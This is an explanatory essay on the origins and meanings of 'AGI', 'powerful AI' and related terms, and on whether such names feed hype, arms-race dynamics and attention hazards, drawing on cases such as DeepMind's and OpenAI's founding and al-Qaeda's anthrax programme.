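# Do terms such as "AGI" and "powerful AI" feed hype, racing and dangerous attention in AI development?

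## What do "AGI", "powerful AI" and "superintelligence" mean, and where did the words come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, unlike a program that can only play chess. The term has no agreed definition, though OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made AGI its stated mission. Several related terms compete with it. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field. "Transformative AI" means AI with a very large effect on society, whether or not it resembles human intelligence. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, introduced "powerful AI" as a substitute for "AGI" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In September 2026 the US government adopted "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*,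 described this as an attempt to rebrand AI with a term that already had a specialist meaning.

Some critics of these terms say they produce hype, meaning claims or expectations that run ahead of the evidence. Others say they encourage racing, in which companies or states compete to develop AI first and each takes less care as a result. Critics also worry about salience, meaning how readily something comes to mind and how much attention it gets. A memorable name might make people notice a dangerous technology they would otherwise have ignored. Defenders reply that people need such words to forecast, warn and legislate.

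The terms have no settled meanings, partly because the people who introduced them needed them for quite different purposes. Even so, both sides often talk as if the meanings were settled.

### The idea came before the names

The idea of a machine that outdoes people at thinking in general, not just at one game or calculation, is older than any of these terms. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke told the BBC in 1964 that computers would start to think and eventually "completely out-think their makers". TechRadar's *How Arthur C Clarke predicted the rise of AGI* (2026) retells the interview as a forecast of AGI, though Clarke did not have that term.

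A year later the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, gave the idea a name and a definition. An "ultraintelligent machine", he wrote, is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because those activities include designing machines, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

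The philosopher John Searle introduced the phrase "strong AI" in 1980 to name, and attack, the thesis that a suitably programmed computer has a mind rather than just simulating one. A machine that could do every job a person does would not settle whether strong AI in Searle's sense is true. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil later used "strong AI" to mean roughly human-level ability, with "narrow AI" as its opposite, so by the 2000s the phrase had two unrelated meanings.

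### How "AGI" got its name twice

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would destabilise relations between evenly matched military powers, because neither could risk starting late in a very fast arms build-up. He defined the term around AI's ability to replace people throughout a war economy. Such systems would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be able to take over from people at nearly every stage of industrial or military work, such as running a mine, piloting an aircraft or planning a battle. They would not need to be conscious or modelled on the brain, he wrote.

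Gubrud, the first author to use the phrase, was warning about an arms race, but that has little significance because the phrase seems to have had little influence at the time. The people who made it popular arrived at it separately and heard of his paper only afterwards.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel tells that second story in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought it too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In an interview, MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel said the first title was wrong because narrow AI is real AI too. He also thought "AGI" lacked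 the pizazz of a name like "Artificial Life", but it was the best suggestion he got.

Goertzel had considered Kurzweil's "strong AI", but its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to people who had built systems like the chess computer Deep Blue, and Searle had already given "strong AI" its philosophical meaning. "AGI" had the advantage of containing "AI", and it also recalled the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) recounts critics' long-standing arguments that the statistics behind g cannot show that a single general ability underlies test results, and that the tests disadvantage some groups of people. Goertzel acknowledged that the term had other weaknesses, since no real system is totally general and nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence means.

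The group mainly wanted a name to rally under, though a sober technical phrase also gave them some protection from ridicule. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), describes the early AGI researchers as persisting after ambitious AI had lost funding and respect. Goertzel told him that anyone who talked then of building real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase".

Sources give different dates. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* says Goertzel popularised the term in 2007, while Goertzel's own post dates the book to 2005. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) dates the coinage to the mid-20th century, which fits "artificial intelligence" but is some forty years too early for "artificial general intelligence".

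### Later terms, and what their authors wanted from them

"Superintelligence" got its standard definition at almost the same time as Gubrud's paper appeared. Bostrom (1997), a philosopher then at the London School of Economics, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every field, from scientific creativity to social skills and general wisdom. The paper, published in a journal in 1998, argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century. Bostrom wanted a threshold for this forecast that did not depend on how it was reached, so he left open whether the intellect would run on one computer, many computers or cultured brain tissue.

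In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a funder that was deciding how much to spend on AI risk, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition covers only consequences, a system could lack many human abilities and still count. This suited a funder that cared about the size of the effect and did not want to argue about whether machines think.

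OpenAI put AGI into a founding document, its Charter, in April 2018. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and made it the company's mission to ensure that such systems benefit all of humanity. AGI was now the name of a product that a company meant to build, and promises about safety and public benefit depended on the term. The wording soon varied. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described the new mission as making machines smarter than people, which is a different and vaguer aim. Brockman and Sutskever's *The OpenAI Mission* (2019), a post that also announced a new legal structure for raising more capital, used "automated systems" where the Charter has "highly autonomous" ones. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "generally smarter than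 humans", without referring to work.

Amodei's "powerful AI" is the most detailed of these definitions. His essay is about what might go right in the five to ten years after such AI arrives, so he had to say what would start the clock. Amodei lists these properties:

- The model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
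- It can use everything available to a person who works remotely, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, and uses them more skilfully than the most capable humans.
- Given a task that takes hours, days or weeks, it goes away and does it, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a smart employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
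- The computing resources that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do.

He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He dislikes the term "AGI", explaining in a footnote that he finds it imprecise and thinks it has picked up science-fiction baggage and hype. Elsewhere in the essay he makes a similar complaint about the tone in which people discuss radical AI futures. He objects to the "vibe" rather than to the claim that the technologies are possible, because he thinks the vibe brings in unstated assumptions about what sort of future is desirable and leads people to take the claims less seriously.

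"Powerful AI" sounds milder than "artificial general intelligence", but Amodei's definition of it is more demanding than many definitions of AGI. A machine that only matched ordinary people at most mental tasks would be AGI on many definitions but would fall well short of his. He kept the list unchanged when he turned from benefits to dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where powerful AI is the level at which he begins to worry about civilisation.

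### One imagined system under several definitions

Suppose a company builds an office system called Clerk. It does bookkeeping, routine programming, contract review, translation and customer service better than the typical employee, and it can work for a week without supervision. Suppose also that such desk work makes up a little more than half of all economically valuable work. Clerk has never produced an original scientific result, and the best specialists in every field still outperform it. It cannot fly an aircraft or operate a robot.

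| Definition | What a system must do to qualify | Does Clerk qualify? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI in *Nanotechnology and International Security* | Replace human intelligence in nearly all industrial and military work | No, because it cannot fly an aircraft |
| AGI in the Charter of OpenAI | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Yes, if "humans" means typical workers |
| AGI as Google defines it, according to TechRadar | Understand or learn any intellectual task that a person can | No, because original research is beyond it |
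| Superintelligence, Bostrom | Be much smarter than the best humans in practically every field | No |
| Transformative AI, Karnofsky | Bring about a change on the scale of the industrial revolution or larger | It depends on what employers and governments do with it |
| Powerful AI, Amodei | Surpass Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, with the other properties on his list | No |

The one clear "yes" could easily change. If desk work fell to just under half of the total, Clerk would stop being AGI under the Charter, even with the same code. The answer also depends on what counts as economically valuable. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that a definition based on economically valuable work treats other work as less valuable, and someone who gave more weight to unpaid care of children or old people would get a different answer. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, which is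 philosophers' term for a concept that both describes and evaluates, like "health". Anyone defining AGI therefore has to decide which abilities matter.

They also find disagreement over whether AGI needs a body and whether its inner workings matter. To pass Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a machine must go into an average American home and make coffee, which rules Clerk out. Some researchers also require human-like processes, while others look only at what the machine can do, in part because results are easier to measure. Science News reports that most of the field has drifted over the years towards the less demanding options. As robotics lagged, "any task a human can do" became "any task a human can do at a computer", and then only the economically valuable part of those tasks.

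Much of the remaining confusion comes from mixing up two separate scales, how many kinds of thing a system can do and how well it does them. Musser's examples are the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (the systems behind chatbots), which were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google looks only at breadth, and concludes that AGI arrived when machines began to have language. By that standard, Clerk would not be the first AGI. By contrast, *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, defines "superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence" as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains, and gives "strong AI" in brackets as a synonym. It therefore treats Searle's thesis about minds, the term in Goertzel's book title and Bostrom's threshold as the same thing.

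The same thing happens with real systems. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said AGI had already been achieved. His working definition was an AI agent whose app goes viral, is briefly worth a billion dollars and then fades. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, used a much broader standard, which covered almost any intellectual task a person does with a computer, and thought the field was 70 to 80 per cent of the way there. The two could have agreed on every fact and still given those answers. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September, both said that AGI had arrived or seemed to have arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither specified a definition or a test this time, and that no test is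 generally accepted, despite several attempts to make AGI measurable.

### The word, the idea and the capability

An investor might buy shares in a company after reading that its new AI model has solved a famous mathematical problem and that the company calls the model AGI. She may have been impressed by the term "AGI", by the idea that machines will soon do most human work, which she would have believed under any name, or simply by the solved problem. Anyone who says that "AGI" attracts money, starts races or frightens the public has to separate the effects of the word, the idea it names, and the capability that already exists.

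Each can act without the others. Good derived his intelligence explosion from an idea alone, decades before the word existed and when no machine was remotely capable of it. In Gubrud's account, a technology race begins because of a belief about capability, not because of vocabulary. He thought nobody was racing to build molecular manufacturing in 1997, and that a race would probably start once the goal seemed to be within about five years' effort. And a firm can hand its customer service to a chatbot to save money without having any opinion about AGI.

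A label effect is the difference between how people acted and how they would have acted had the same idea and the same results gone by another name. For example, an investor might buy shares after a company announces "AGI". If the investor would have bought them just as readily had the company announced "a very capable general model", the word didn't affect the purchase, however prominent it was in the announcement.

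Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the parent term, "artificial intelligence", was a marketing term from its first use. John McCarthy coined it for a funding proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth in 1956. On Bender's account, he and his co-authors needed a term that would tie together diverse problems, appeal to the funder and distance them from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. In *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, an excerpt from his book *Obsolete*, the journalist Garrison Lovely replies that companies do abuse the term, but that it accurately describes what the founders hoped to build. Both could be right, because Bender's evidence concerns McCarthy's motives and Lovely's concerns the term's accuracy. Neither kind of evidence shows whether the label itself had an effect. To find that out, one would need to know whether the Rockefeller Foundation,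 the prospective funder, would have judged the same proposal differently under a duller name.

Goertzel's book is a clearer case, since its contents were the same whichever title he chose. He expected "Artificial General Intelligence" to annoy people less than "Real AI" would, and he told MIRI that the reaction to the chosen term was generally positive. This is one editor's guess about the effect of a label, and it wasn't tested by publishing the book under the other title. But Goertzel evidently believed in such effects, since he wrote that terminology makes "a lot more difference than it 'should'".

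The comparison is usually messier because something else changes along with the word. When Amodei replaced "AGI" with "powerful AI", he also gave a new, more demanding definition. If readers react differently to his term, the abilities listed in that definition may be the cause. Similarly, Brockman and Huang made their claims about AGI within days of the release of GPT-6 Astra, so anyone who changed course that week was responding to a stronger system as well as a bolder description.

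The test also compares only one name with another, and some of the influence of "AGI" may come from the research having a name at all. Researchers who shared Goertzel's ambition could find one another's work under a common heading, and they went on to hold conferences under it. "Real AI" might have served that purpose nearly as well, in which case having a title mattered much more than which of the two was chosen.

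## Can naming a technology draw dangerous attention to it?

A name that helps researchers find one another can also help dangerous or careless people find the research. The name can then do harm even if everything published under it is true and has been in print for years. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced the standard terms for this worry.

Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the actual or potential spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He set false information aside because many of its harms are obvious. A blueprint for a nuclear weapon is a data hazard. The general idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb is an idea hazard, because a well-prepared developer could work out the details alone. An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to a potent idea increases the risk, even though the idea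 is already "known".

Bostrom was writing about topics of discussion, but the definition extends easily to names. The phrase "artificial general intelligence" contains no instructions for building anything, and it is neither true nor false. But it can make an idea easier to notice, remember and look up, and it might also stir people up. Bostrom has a separate category, the evocation hazard, for vivid wording that provokes reactions that dry prose would not. This is close to Amodei's complaint about the science-fiction baggage of "AGI".

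A name can also drive capable people away. Bostrom points out that serious academics may avoid a topic that attracts cranks, for fear of looking like cranks themselves, which he calls a signalling hazard. "AGI" had this problem for years. Hannah Fry, who presents Google DeepMind's podcast, recalled on the show that Shane Legg, who had suggested the term to Goertzel, was talking about AGI when people considered it "the lunatic fringe".

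When a name does attract dangerous attention, the harm comes about in steps:

1. An idea is public, but few of the people who could act on it give it any thought.
2. A name or a warning makes the idea stand out from the many others in print.
3. Someone with the means to act on it notices.
4. That person judges it worth pursuing.
5. They pursue it, and cause harm that they would not otherwise have caused.

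Standing out matters because an adversary has countless ways to do harm and faces what Bostrom calls a "vast search task" in finding the best one. If a government talks constantly about defending against viruses, its enemies may conclude that viruses are worth exploring as weapons. The better the defenders are at identifying their own weaknesses, the more their conclusions help an attacker.

### What al-Zawahiri wrote about biological weapons

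The usual real-world example comes from al-Qaeda. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent a message to Muhammad Atef, the group's military chief. Alan Cullison of the Wall Street Journal later found it on one of two computers he bought in Kabul, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reprints a long extract. Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book on the subject, and he wrote of the weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had done this, he explained, by worrying aloud again and again that people could make them simply, from easily available materials. A month later he and Atef started a weapons programme.

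Al-Zawahiri seems to confess here that Western warnings gave al-Qaeda the idea, and people often cite him that way, though his wording supports a slightly narrower claim. He wrote "these weapons", which Bergen, in *The Osama bin Laden I Know*, glosses as chemical and biological weapons. Most of the message is about germs, but the attached reading list included a book on chemical warfare. More importantly for the question of names, al-Zawahiri did not mention any term that had caught his eye. He was drawn by the claim that the weapons were easy to make, and would presumably have been just as interested if the Americans had used a different word for them.

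The warnings were right that such weapons could be terrible, but the claim that they were simple was also badly misleading. Even the American and Soviet germ-weapon programmes, with large expert teams, ran into serious difficulties, according to the Combating Terrorism Center. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult that tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, had only a harmless vaccine strain. Al-Qaeda began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, its first microbiologist failed to obtain a dangerous strain, and the group abandoned its laboratory when the United States and its allies invaded Afghanistan in 2001. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard requires the information to be true, so the standard example fits only partly.

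Al-Zawahiri's account of al-Qaeda may also be inaccurate. George Tenet, a former CIA director, thought that Aum's 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway had prompted al-Qaeda's interest. Bin Laden had called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a "religious duty" in 1998, and al-Qaeda's structure, which dated from the early 1990s, included a committee for them. Harmouch (2026) attributes the weapons work to the leaders' longstanding ambition, which they saw as an obligation. The Combating Terrorism Center suggests that "the enemy" may have been William Cohen, the US defence secretary. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city.

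These accounts are compatible if al-Qaeda already wanted a weapon of mass destruction and the American warnings pointed it towards germs. In that case, the defenders did part of the search that Bostrom describes. Al-Zawahiri's message is fairly good evidence, since he had no obvious reason to flatter his enemies in private. But it concerns an argument that senior officials repeated, which is much more than a label.

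### A simple model of the added risk

Suppose that N people or organisations could act on an idea but are not yet aware of it. Each has a probability p of coming across its name, and each one that does has a probability q of pursuing the idea as a result. Every new pursuer adds an amount of harm h. Researchers and officials may come across the name too and do something protective, which removes an amount of risk R. Then:

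**added risk = N × p × q × h − R**

The example below uses invented numbers. In it, 200 actors could pursue the idea, and each one that does raises the chance of a disaster by half a percentage point.

| | Obscure idea | Famous idea that officials also know about | Famous idea that officials have ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capable actors not yet aware (N) | 190 | 4 | 4 |
| Chance of coming across the name (p) | 20% | 90% | 90% |
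| Chance of then pursuing the idea (q) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| New pursuers (N × p × q) | 1.9 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Risk they add, in percentage points | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Risk that protective actors remove (R) | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Net change in risk | +0.65 | +0.06 | −0.11 |

Publicity for the famous idea reaches nearly everyone who has not heard of it, but it adds less than a tenth as much risk because so few actors are still unaware. For the same reason, publicity for a single idea adds less risk over time. If each year's publicity reaches a fifth of the actors who are still unaware, 38 of the 190 learn of the idea in the first year, about 30 in the second, and only 4 in the eleventh.

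Publicity also stops attracting new protective attention once the people who could provide it already know about the technology. Whether more publicity is good or bad therefore depends on who is still unaware, not just on how famous the technology is. If everyone who could build it already knows about it but the people who could regulate it do not, publicity reduces the risk, as in the last column.

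The model treats each actor as either aware of an idea or not, so it leaves out the harm a name could do by making a known idea more salient. Bostrom argues that more discussion can increase the danger from an idea that is already public. Somebody may have known about an idea for years and take it seriously only when everyone starts talking about it. In the famous case, 196 actors already know. If a burst of publicity makes each of them 0.1 percentage points more likely to pursue the idea, that adds 196 × 0.001 × 0.5, or about 0.1 percentage points of risk, slightly more than the newly aware actors add. When almost everyone already knows, there is little danger of telling people something new, but a name could still prompt them to pursue the idea, for instance by making them fear that a rival will get there first.

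The label accounts for only part of the added risk. Suppose that a dull name would have reached 15 per cent of the unaware actors in the obscure case instead of 20 per cent. The catchier name then accounts for a quarter of the 0.95 points, about 0.24, and the rest comes from publicising the idea at all. The catchier name may also have reached a few more protective people.

### DeepMind's first investor

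In 2010, when Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, AGI was still an obscure idea. It was public, but nearly everyone with money ignored it. If the name ever drew attention that changed the course of AI, this is a likely case.

The term "AGI" did not draw DeepMind's founders, so neither Legg nor Hassabis belonged to N in the model. Legg had proposed the term eight years earlier, so he can hardly have learned of the idea from it. Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that the company "planned for success even back in 2010", when nothing was working.

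The other candidate is Peter Thiel, the Silicon Valley investor who provided DeepMind's first major funding. The founders reached him through the Singularity Summit, an annual conference run by the institute that later became MIRI. *Demis Hassabis*, a DeepMind page about an interview with Hassabis, lists his 2010 talk there as "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI". But Thiel already supported the institute, so he knew about the idea and lacked a team to back. The conference itself was named not after AGI but after the "singularity", an older term for the point at which self-improving machines would make the future unpredictable.

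Hassabis says he used chess to win Thiel over. After preparing for a year, he went to a party at Thiel's house and talked about why the bishop and the knight are worth the same although their strengths differ. "I thought that would be my unique hook in", he said in a New York Times interview quoted by Business Insider (2023). Chess explains how the conversation started, but presumably not why Thiel invested. For that, he had to believe that machines with general intelligence were possible and worth building. Even so, the influence that can be traced came mostly from personal contact, between people who met because they shared a belief in the idea. At most, the term "AGI" helped Thiel understand quickly what kind of company this was.

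### Musk, Bostrom's book and OpenAI

The closest parallel to the al-Zawahiri message is a conversation between Hassabis and Elon Musk, described in *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on interviews with more than 80 people. Musk said he planned to colonise Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there and destroyed them. Musk had not thought of that danger and was speechless. Soon afterwards he invested in DeepMind to be closer to the creation of the technology.

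This case includes every step of the mechanism. A capable person was unaware of a particular danger, somebody warned him, and he responded by investing in the thing he had been warned about. The word "superintelligent" comes from the reporters' paraphrase, so it's unclear whether Hassabis used it. The choice of word hardly matters, since the point about Mars would have been just as alarming if he had said "machines much cleverer than we are".

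Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argues at length that superintelligent machines might escape human control. Musk recommended it publicly that August and said that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He had already invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in January 2014, so the book did not bring him into AI, as people sometimes claim. It may well have strengthened a fear he already had and given him better reasons for it. Bostrom had defined the word "superintelligence" in 1997, but it had no comparable effect for seventeen years. By 2014, the word was accompanied by a book-length argument, and AI worked much better.

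Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, in large part, for Musk, because he did not trust Google with AGI. He personally knew the man he was worried about, Larry Page, then Google's chief executive. Metz and colleagues describe Page as a guest at a birthday party for Musk's family and friends that July. The decision to start a rival laboratory rested both on what AGI might do and on distrust of the people who would otherwise control it. Both would still have been reasons to start one if AGI had been called something else.

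### Altman on Yudkowsky

The strongest statement that warnings about AGI accelerated it comes from Altman, who had become chief executive of OpenAI. It concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI, who has argued for most of his career that superhuman AI is likely to kill everyone. In February 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter, reproduces the post. Altman gave three reasons:

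- Yudkowsky got "many of us" interested in AGI.
- He helped DeepMind to get funding when AGI was far outside the range of respectable opinion.
- He was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman is a good source on what interested him and why he and his colleagues started OpenAI, but less so on who did the most to accelerate AGI, which would require comparing Yudkowsky with the people who invented the methods and paid for the chips. He was also answering a critic who had publicly blamed the leaders of AI companies a couple of months earlier, and telling Yudkowsky that he had helped create those companies was an effective reply. Yudkowsky regards the launch of OpenAI as a catastrophe.

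The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also reports that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, which gives some support to the claim about DeepMind. But on OpenAI it only quotes Altman's post, so it adds no independent evidence.

Each of the three reasons points to a cause other than vocabulary. The interest came from years of essays and arguments, and the funding from an introduction. In OpenAI's case, people most likely accepted Yudkowsky's claim that AGI would be enormously powerful but drew the opposite conclusion about what to do, deciding that if somebody was going to build it, it had better be them. This is a serious problem for anyone who warns about a technology, because the power that makes the warning urgent also makes the technology attractive. Replacing "AGI" with a blander term would not have helped Yudkowsky much, since he would still have had to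 explain that the technology could outthink everyone alive.

### The idea was public, and other people noticed it too

One reply is that the idea was already public, since Clarke, Good and Kurzweil had all discussed it. Bostrom would not accept that as a complete answer, because an attention hazard by definition concerns ideas that are already out. But the earlier discussion does reduce N, particularly among computer scientists, whose field began with the hope of making machines think. The people who had never considered the idea seriously were mostly investors and executives, and results seem to have persuaded at least some of them. *The Scouts*, a podcast episode about this period, attributes Google's purchase of DeepMind to the company's demonstration of AI playing Atari games. Bostrom likewise notes that showing something to be possible can prompt others to copy it, and a working demonstration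 can do that whatever its makers call it.

The other reply concerns R, the risk that protective actors remove. *The Scouts* also describes a meeting in early 2015 between people building advanced AI, such as Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, and people who feared it, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Musk. One speaker recalls that the two groups had mostly not talked before then, and that each thought the other crazy or reckless. Many AI researchers feared that complaints about safety would hurt their funding. The meeting helped make safety a normal subject for people who built AI. Yudkowsky's writing also strongly influenced effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and its members went on to fund and staff much of the research on AI safety. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg told Patel that DeepMind tests its models for dangerous capabilities,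 studies their inner workings and does research on governance.

Nobody has measured how much risk any of this removed, and the benefits and harms are hard to separate because the same attention often produced both. Sutskever and Musk attended the 2015 meeting, and both were founders of OpenAI before the year was out. People even disagree about whether attracting such founders increased or reduced the risk. Yudkowsky counts the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI as harm. Others who share some of his fears think the field is in better hands than if hedge funds or ordinary technology companies had led it. If they are right, drawing those founders in reduced the risk.

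Avoiding a name is most likely to help when an idea is still obscure, many people might misuse it, and those who might guard against it already know about it. Bostrom writes that often "the best response is no response", and that clumsy attempts at suppression can backfire because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. The British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir that Bostrom calls rather dull, helped make it a bestseller. He suggests that people can instead be selective about what they investigate and publicise, or choose a less harmful format. In 2002, a duller title for Goertzel's book might conceivably have kept a few people away from AGI. Now that AI companies sell their systems to the public, anyone can try them to see what the technology can do, so changing its name would hide very little.

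## Does the word "AGI" encourage exaggerated claims?

Even a name that hides very little can affect what people promise. Sociologists have studied promises about technology since the 1990s, in a field called the sociology of expectations. The Dutch researcher Harro van Lente described its best-known mechanism, by which a promise becomes a requirement. Somebody promises that a technology will do something remarkable. If enough people believe it, engineers turn the promise into targets, funders ask about progress towards them, and anyone who ignores the technology has to explain why. In a 2006 review, van Lente, Mads Borup and others stressed that expectations guide what people do as well as describe what might happen.

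A claim about a technology can go beyond the evidence and later come true because people worked to meet it. Moore's law is a standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular rate. Chip makers planned around the doubling, partly because each expected its rivals to keep up, and this helped the forecast hold for decades. According to a post from 4S, the Society for Social Studies of Science, excitement about a technology also brings in resources and new people, but it clouds judgement and draws attention away from necessary infrastructure work.

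AGI has partly followed the same path. In 2002 it was a working title for a book about an unfashionable ambition, and by 2018 it was a company's mission. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, wrote in 2025 that talk of AGI makes AI's progress seem inevitable, because if one company does not achieve it, another will. But while chip makers could see whether they had missed the number set by Moore's law, AGI has no such number, so people can announce it early or postpone it for years and nobody can prove them wrong.

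### Six traps for researchers

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for a leading machine-learning conference, makes the most detailed case against the term. Its sixteen authors include all three who wrote *Unsocial Intelligence*. The paper describes six "traps" that make it hard for researchers to choose good goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

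One trap they describe, the Illusion of Consensus, is that the term "AGI" hides disagreement about what it means. People who share a term assume that they share a goal, and the more familiar "AGI" becomes in newspapers and marketing, the less often anyone asks what it means. They don't object to the disagreement itself, and they point out that scholars also disagree about what "privacy" and "fairness" mean, and that open disagreement has helped people adapt the concept of privacy to new circumstances.

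Vagueness also leads to what they call "Supercharging Bad Science". If nobody has said exactly what AGI is, no experiment can show that a system lacks it, and a researcher can interpret almost any result as a step towards it. It also becomes harder to tell whether a test measures what it is supposed to, and whether researchers chose their hypothesis before or after seeing the results. One of the paper's examples is a team that described a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination". That claim is inflated, but the inflated word is "imagination", which suggests that researchers can exaggerate without mentioning AGI.

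Presuming Value-Neutrality means treating a choice about values, such as which abilities count as intelligence, as purely technical. The paper's example is "universal intelligence", a mathematical measure that Shane Legg developed with Marcus Hutter.

In a Goal Lottery, researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives, without good scientific or social reasons for it. Deep learning, for instance, benefited from luck because the chips that happened to be widely available in the 2010s suited it much better than other approaches to AI. As examples of incentives, the authors cite OpenAI's definition of AGI in terms of economically valuable work and the habit of chasing top scores on popular tests. They are wary even of the ARC tests, which François Chollet designed to encourage a wider range of approaches, because media attention turns them into another score to chase.

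Generality Debt takes its name from "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that take more work to fix later. A developer who promises a system that can do anything can put off deciding what it is for. The paper identifies eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, from the variety of tasks a system performs to whether it can handle data unlike its training data. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, which a product meant for every environment doesn't have.

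The last trap is Normalized Exclusion, in which the people whom AI will affect, and experts in fields other than computing, have little say over its goals. The authors argue that AGI makes this worse because its supporters promise to serve everybody and to replace experts in many fields, and because the current approach to building it needs more computing power than universities can afford. They also mention a reported agreement under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits, which is not a goal that patients or teachers would have chosen.

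Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers avoid the traps by stating highly specific goals, pursuing many goals by many methods, and including more communities and disciplines in choosing the goals. For example, they suggest spreading computing power more evenly among lines of research instead of devoting most of it to AGI.

An obvious reply is that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better. A group at Google DeepMind had already proposed levels of AGI, similar to the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. The authors accept that such work avoids some of the traps, and they say that they cannot rule out a version of the goal that avoids the rest. They still reject the proposal, for three reasons:

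- People usually want AGI as a goal because it would unite the field, and a single goal conflicts with having many specific ones.
- However well somebody defines it, "AGI" now has cultural associations that encourage unscientific thinking. "Intelligence" and "generality" both sound useful for almost anything, so people with an interest in AI can attach utopias or disasters to the term and ask for more power and money.
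- If the field needs one overall goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings.

Of the three points, only the one about cultural associations concerns the word itself. It is plausible, but the authors argue for it without testing it, for example by comparing how people react to the same result with and without the term. Their own overall goal, benefiting human beings, has a similar problem to the term "AGI". Nearly everyone, including OpenAI, supports that goal as worded, but its supporters can disagree about almost everything else. The authors answer that democratic deliberation could settle what counts as a benefit. If so, it could presumably help to settle what counts as AGI too.

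### Objections to the word, the goal and the forecast

Other critics worry more about what powerful people can justify by mentioning AGI than about research methods. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call it a vague term for a technology that will "somehow lead to endless abundance". They argue that belief in AGI makes a program that predicts words well look capable of running social services or solving climate change, and that it gives people an excuse to abandon other scientific and social work on the grounds that AGI will take care of everything. They quote former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as saying that nobody should worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change.

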